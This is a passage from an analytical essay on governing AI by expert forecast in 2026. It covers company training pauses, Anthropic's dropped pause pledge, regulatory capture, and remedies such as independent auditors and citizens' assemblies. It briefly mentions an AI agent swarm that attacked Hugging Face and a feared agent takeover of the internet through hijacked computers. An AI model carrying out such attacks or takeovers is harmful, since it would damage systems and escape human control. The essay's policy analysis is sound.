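OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks that summer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it gave the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. It held back a large training run for longer, and restarted it on 28 August once new security requirements were in place. OpenAI could meet this condition because it concerned the safeguards and didn't require proof that the next model would be harmless. But OpenAI had written the requirements itself and decided when it had met them.

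### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In 2025 Anthropic still said it was committed to not training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Its February 2026 policy dropped the pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The news site Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

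Anthropic says the change separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that one company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, citing a RAND report which found that nobody can currently protect model weights against the most capable state hackers. Instead of making firm commitments, it will publish safety goals and grade its own progress. It will also report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts will review those reports in some circumstances.

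This argument has some merit, because a promise that a company cannot keep gives false reassurance, and a pause by one careful developer might mostly help a less careful one. But the pledge mattered only when keeping it would be expensive, and Anthropic changed it before that happened. Competitors and critics could have predicted the change from the company's incentives. A voluntary pledge is therefore weak evidence of what a company will do under pressure.

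Laws like California's SB 53 may strengthen such promises, because they can penalize a large developer for breaking its own published plan. They also give developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic revised its policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect, though it gave other reasons and there is no evidence that the law influenced the change. Anthropic delayed training in November 2026, which showed that a company can still pause without a pledge, but nobody outside the company could have required it to do so.

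### The answers compared

| | US chip controls | Compute thresholds | Biology safeguards | Restrictions on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Chinese weapons and surveillance; a smaller American lead | Catastrophes involving very capable models | AI helps a novice make a biological weapon | Severe cyberattacks, by users or by the model itself |
| Evidence at the time | Official claims and a few public cases | Strong on compute and capability, weak on danger | Better results on tasks that stand in for weapons work | A few days of tests and expert opinion |
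| Who judged it | US officials, and later the president | The Biden government, EU and state legislators | Anthropic and OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Trigger | A policy review | A set number of operations | The companies' own uncertainty about the danger | "Cannot rule out", then the Critical designation |
| What would lift it | No stated finding | In the EU, a successful argument that the model is an exception; in the US, a political decision | For Opus 4, a finding that it falls below the threshold | For paused training, new security requirements; for limits on hacking, no stated finding |
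| What people learnt later | Controls hampered Chinese developers but did not stop them; the effect on weapons is unknown | Capable models can fall below the thresholds | Mid-2025 models gave novices little clear help; the trial could have missed a real effect | Astra had the ability; the safeguards' long-term reliability is unknown |

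## What governing by expert forecast does to politics

For most of these controls, hardly anyone outside the government or company responsible could check the reasoning beforehand. Critics of anticipatory action think this way of governing harms democratic politics even when the forecasts turn out to be right. Some of their complaints are much better supported than others.

### Choices presented as technical necessities

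Suppose experts tell a government that licensing AI developers would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 6%. A minister can then announce licensing as the obvious response, even though the figures do not determine who should pay for it, which companies would gain, or how long people would wait for new medicines in return for the lower risk. Presenting such a choice between values or interests as a technical necessity is called depoliticisation.

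Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, studied how academics write about existential risk from AI. They searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024, found 233 records, and ended up with 81 relevant papers. Many of the papers included calculations of probabilities, dates or thresholds. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures seem impartial and turn whoever produces them into an expert on the future. They add that to claim a measure would lower the risk by a given percentage is implicitly to demand that measure.

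The sampled papers disagree too much to make a choice look technical when taken together. One speculates that progress in language models could reduce the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Forecasts like these can make a choice look technical only if officials hear just one of them.

Bareis and colleagues also claim that the story of catastrophic AI is already creating "political lock-in effects". They support this with examples rather than measurements. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, repeated the warning about extinction in a 2023 speech. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has often warned about losing control of AI, became chair of a working group on Europe's code of practice for AI. The Center for AI Safety helped draft California's bill SB 1047.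 These examples show that the warnings had influence, but SB 1047 did not create lock-in, because Governor Newsom vetoed it. Bareis and colleagues also count the investor Marc Andreessen among those who helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy, although he is one of the best-known critics of the idea.

The evidence of depoliticisation is better in narrower fields, such as the flood planning that Barquet and colleagues studied and the UN reports that Martini analysed. In American politics as a whole, warnings about AI seem to have had nearly the opposite effect, since parties now compete over the subject. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take over both houses of Congress in January 2027, and quotes the view that voters in the midterm elections showed they were "unhappy about AI".

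### Urgency and blame

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Dario Amodei complained that AI moves much faster than the people who make laws about it. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If a danger will arrive before the usual hearings and consultations are over, they start to seem dispensable. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, within seven weeks of the attacks of September 2001. The House of Representatives voted on the final bill the day after its sponsors introduced it.

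Nothing similar has happened with laws on AI, which Stanton describes as largely stalled in Congress. Urgency has mostly shortened debate where officials could act without legislators, as they did when they shut down Fable and Mythos. It can also be a reason for more debate. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei's September essay (2026), argued that slowing down AI would give society more time for public deliberation. A forecast of imminent danger can therefore support rushing a law, which cuts debate short, or delaying a technology, which does not.

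Critics also complain that forecasts make hesitation look like negligence. After an earthquake killed more than 300 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for falsely reassuring residents. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014, but experts who followed the case had already learnt that reassurance is riskier for them than warning, because an expert who says only that a danger "cannot be ruled out" will rarely end up in court.

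Hesitation is sometimes negligent, as it was with asbestos. But in the American debate about AI, the people accused of negligence are often those who want to slow down. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that President Trump responded to Amodei's essay by calling fear of AI a "hoax", and quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins." His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". These are also forecasts of disaster, and they make a pause look negligent.

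### Dangers and alternatives that drop out of view

In a June 2023 editorial, the editors of *Nature* asked people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public debates risk, uses the editorial as a leading example of critics who want to push existential risk aside. The editors worried that attention is limited, and that concern about extinction leaves less of it for biased algorithms or faked pornography.

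In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea on the public in three preregistered online survey experiments. They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

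People who had read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently worry less about immediate harms. In the May experiment they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the editors of *Nature* might have predicted. But this result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, all groups thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

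The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people indifferent to present harms. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of such coverage, and weaker still about legislators, who have limited time and cannot act on every danger that a survey respondent might rate as serious. In California, at least, legislators seem to have found time for both future risks and present harms. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI, several of them about deepfakes. We can't know what else the legislature would have passed if it had not spent time on SB 1047.

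Forecasts may also narrow the range of responses that people consider. Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the 81 papers they reviewed discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and political conditions. Someone who notices that steady progress requires enormous data centres may ask whether a government should permit them, rather than taking that progress for granted and looking for ways to cope with it. The finding partly reflects which databases Bareis and colleagues searched. Researchers who work on compute thresholds and chip controls write about little other than these dependencies, but they often publish outside the journals in those databases.

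Amodei's proposals are a clearer example of a narrowed choice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which leaves only the speed and the safeguards to discuss. One of his reasons is the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. Many people reject his reasons, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some critics of the September essay wanted to stop the technology entirely. A legislature that began with Amodei's five principles would have skipped the debate over whether to stop or pause development.

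### Measures that outlive their reason

President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. Three days after the attacks of September 2001, President Bush declared another, which his successors have also renewed. Critics of anticipatory action would expect these renewals, because no event can prove that a possible attack will never come.

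But many other precautions have ended. Biologists relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA within a few years, and governments lifted the Covid-19 lockdowns. So far, controls on AI have disappeared more often than they have become permanent. Trump revoked Biden's reporting order after 15 months, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the United States began allowing sales of stronger chips to China before tightening other parts of the controls.

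These measures on AI burdened large American companies, which can argue for relief in Washington or change their own rules. The sanctions under the Iran emergency mostly burden foreigners, and Britain's detention of terrorism suspects burdened people with very little political influence. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that a measure's survival may depend more on whom it burdens than on whether the threat has a clear end.

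### The charge of regulatory capture

Forecasts give power to people with private knowledge of a technology, because others have to ask them what it will soon be able to do. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. He also worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. METR had investigated the attack, so outsiders could check that part of his case. They had much less evidence about the speed of progress, because most of it was inside a few companies.

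Amodei proposed three steps to slow the growth of AI's abilities until safety work could keep up. Companies would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He linked the plan to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of AI companies. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within two days.

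Trump asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The economist George Stigler had given an answer in 1971, when he argued that an industry generally acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. This can happen because the cost of obeying a rule does not rise in proportion to a company's size. Audits costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of annual revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 40% at one that earns $50 million.

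Amodei's critics included people who agree on little else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that his proposals would stifle new companies and protect established ones. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but opposes leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. China's state-run *Global Times*, which Alberto quotes, accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

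The comparison with a cartel is partly justified. Companies in a cartel agree to produce less than they would if they competed, and an agreed limit on progress would do something similar, which is why it might need an exemption from competition law. Amodei writes that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and he is surely right that a company will slow down more readily if its rivals do too. But the agreement would also help the leading companies stay ahead.

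### Self-interest or sincere warning

Nobody can observe Amodei's motives, but self-interest and sincere concern should sometimes lead to different behaviour. A company seeking protection would usually want a single national law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. Amodei has asked for nearly the opposite, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Under his proposal, federal law would set a minimum standard in most areas, companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness, and regulators could stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

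The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. This answers much of the complaint about start-ups, though a start-up would come under the rules just as it became a serious competitor.

A sincere company should also be willing to make some sacrifices before the law requires them. Besides delaying its next model, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It is also trying a rule that bars a new leading model from helping to improve the next generation's abilities for its first 14 days. The law Amodei wants would make companies wait 60 to 90 days. The gap is weak evidence of whether Anthropic is sincere, because it could reflect a sincere company's fear of losing ground to its rivals or an insincere one's wish for a good reputation with little sacrifice.

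Other facts support the sceptics. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. The sale went ahead in November. The company also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 that month, and its shares rose 5% on the day the second essay appeared, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

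The timing is harder to interpret. Amodei asked the Senate for compulsory testing and auditing in 2023, when Anthropic was far from leading the industry, which counts in his favour. But he thinks slowing down made little sense then, and he came to support it when his company was "currently winning" the race (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Amodei says earlier models were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from, and compares studying them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. This explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient for him. We would learn more if Anthropic fell behind and still wanted strict rules, or if the new Congress proposed a stricter law than Amodei's and he supported it.

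Employees' warnings raise the same question. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. Giving up money is strong evidence that he meant what he said, though it does not show that he was right. Employees who sign an open letter risk much less, especially at a company whose chief executive links to it approvingly.

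A company can profit from a true warning, as makers of smoke alarms do. Outsiders do not need to determine the company's motives if they can check its evidence. Even complete sincerity is a poor reason to let a company write the rules when outsiders cannot check the evidence.

Companies may also benefit from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because it could give Congress a reason not to pass a law. Trump and six companies signed this voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president welcomed it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The accord is weak evidence of the capture that critics of Amodei fear,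 because an unenforceable agreement does little to keep out new competitors.

### The case for relying on forecasts

A government that waits for evidence before regulating AI is also making a choice about the future. If it regulates only after a disaster, it has in effect decided that harm to the first victims will be its evidence.

The public relies on experts in every technical field. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide, a new sedative, because she thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate, though she had no proof that it was dangerous. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in countries that had allowed it. Very few Americans could have judged the data themselves, but hardly anyone would now call her refusal an attack on democracy.

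Kelsey's authority came from a law that Congress had passed and could change, and she did not work for a drug company. She was judging a product that already existed, and later cases could show whether her doubts were right. Someone who forecasts an AI takeover lacks that kind of feedback, and many such forecasters work for AI companies. So the example supports giving experts authority over AI under similar conditions, but it does not justify trusting anyone who has the expertise.

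Anderson, whose work many critics draw on, opposes condemning all action against anticipated threats. This is sensible, because the same reasoning that led to indefinite detention also led governments to protect the ozone layer. Critics have a stronger case when they ask who judged a particular forecast, who bears the burden of acting on it, and whether anyone can reverse the decision.

### Humility and open advice

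In a 2003 essay, the science scholar Sheila Jasanoff argued that governments rely too heavily on methods for predicting and controlling risk. These methods concentrate on what experts know and tend to settle political questions before the public can discuss them. She proposed adding "technologies of humility", habits and institutions for dealing with the limits of prediction. They would address how people frame a problem, who is vulnerable, how costs and benefits are distributed, and how people can learn from experience.

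OpenAI decided to give its strongest hacking model only to vetted customers. The problem could be framed as dangerous tools in the wrong hands, or as old software that nobody has paid to repair. A small hospital may be more vulnerable than a bank but less likely to pass the vetting. Customers who pass can find flaws first, and outsiders will learn whether the arrangement worked only if somebody reports its failures. These concerns do not show that the restriction was wrong, but they suggest further measures, such as free repairs for hospitals, that an estimate of the model's abilities would not suggest.

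Andy Stirling wants experts to give "plural and conditional" advice. They would set out several reasonable options, and the assumptions and values that lead to each, instead of making a single recommendation. In a 2010 article in *Nature*, he compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Each study gave a fairly narrow range, but the results differed so widely between studies that a government could have found support for almost any ranking of the technologies.

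In the earlier example of a $1 trillion halt to AI development, experts giving plural advice would say that the halt is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 20%, and would name the experts on each side. This would make it harder for officials to present their own decisions as the experts', but easier for them to pick whichever option they already favoured. Companies could also exploit the disagreement between experts, as tobacco companies exploited scientific doubt. The best protection is probably to make officials explain publicly why they chose one set of assumptions over another.

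*The Anticipatory Governance of Sustainable Futures* (Muiderman, 2022) distinguishes four approaches to governing the future. The examples in the last column apply them to AI.

| How people regard the future | What they do now | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probable: experts can estimate what will happen | Plan and reduce risks | Using a Delphi survey to decide which dangers to regulate |
| Plausible: several futures could happen | Prepare for all of them | The Ottawa workshop's scenarios for 2030 |
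| Pluralistic: people can create different futures | Mobilise people and develop alternatives together | Asking citizens what they want AI for, if anything |
| Performative: images of the future affect the present | Question the images and their politics | Martini's study of the UN reports |

Muiderman studied how people planned for climate change and the future of food, mainly in West Africa, South Asia, South-East Asia and Central America. Most of the practitioners mixed several approaches, and some invited participants to imagine very different futures. But the resulting policies were rather technocratic and based on prediction, because officials fitted people's ideas into existing plans. Her finding may not carry over to AI, where fewer plans exist, but it is still a warning that inviting the public to discuss the future may change nothing.

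### Do the remedies work?

There is very little evidence about how well these remedies work for AI, so it has to come mostly from other fields. Expiry dates have a mixed record. Those in the Patriot Act forced Congress to vote, but legislators changed the law only when they had learnt something new. The act had 16 surveillance powers due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept extending another, which the government had secretly used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked documents about it and one year after an official review found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation.

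Published triggers and exit conditions work best when people agree on what to measure. American states have long paid extra weeks of unemployment benefit when unemployment passes a set level, and stopped when it falls. No one has a comparable measure of AI's danger. A time limit can partly replace such a measure. Amodei's proposed waiting period, for example, would end after 60 to 90 days unless the regulator extended it. Once it ended, the company could resume without proving its model harmless. But a fixed period may end before anyone understands a dangerous model, so a regulator would need the staff to decide quickly whether to extend it.

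Experimental evidence supports using evaluators who are truly independent of those they evaluate. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year trial with 473 factories. For about half of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

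The White House Accord is closer to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years as an evaluator. Even a scrupulous firm would find it hard to ignore who was paying it. Governments could fix this fairly cheaply by collecting fees from all developers and assigning the evaluators themselves.

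Evaluators also need someone to act on what they find. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Karpf replies that those supervisors matter only because the government can punish a bank. Even the power to punish may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems in time.

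Regular review by legislators has often become a formality. A 1976 law requires Congress to meet every six months to consider whether each national emergency should end, but for decades it hardly ever did. In Britain, Parliament replaced the Belmarsh detentions in 2005 with control orders, which could confine suspects to their homes for much of the day. Parliament had to vote on the orders every year, and it renewed them each time until it replaced them with a milder version in 2011. Judges loosened them in 2007 by ruling that an 18-hour curfew was unlawful. Legislators rarely see the secret evidence behind such measures, and they risk blame if they end one just before an attack. An independent report before each vote would help with the secrecy, but legislators would still risk blame for ending a measure.

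Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly chosen people to hear evidence and make recommendations, which have sometimes influenced national policy. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended that the country allow abortion. The question went to a public vote the following year, and 66% of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. In France, 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate change, and President Macron promised to pass on nearly all of them unfiltered. But his government could choose which to keep, and it weakened or dropped many. In 2021, the citizens rated its response 3.3 out of 10.

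A citizens' assembly on AI could decide how much risk people are willing to accept and what they want in return, which no expert survey can do. It would be much worse at judging whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems. It would also depend on the experts who briefed it, so the organisers would have to include people who disagree about the danger. They should also let the citizens discuss whether to build more powerful AI at all, which a company seeking advice on its safeguards would be unlikely to ask.
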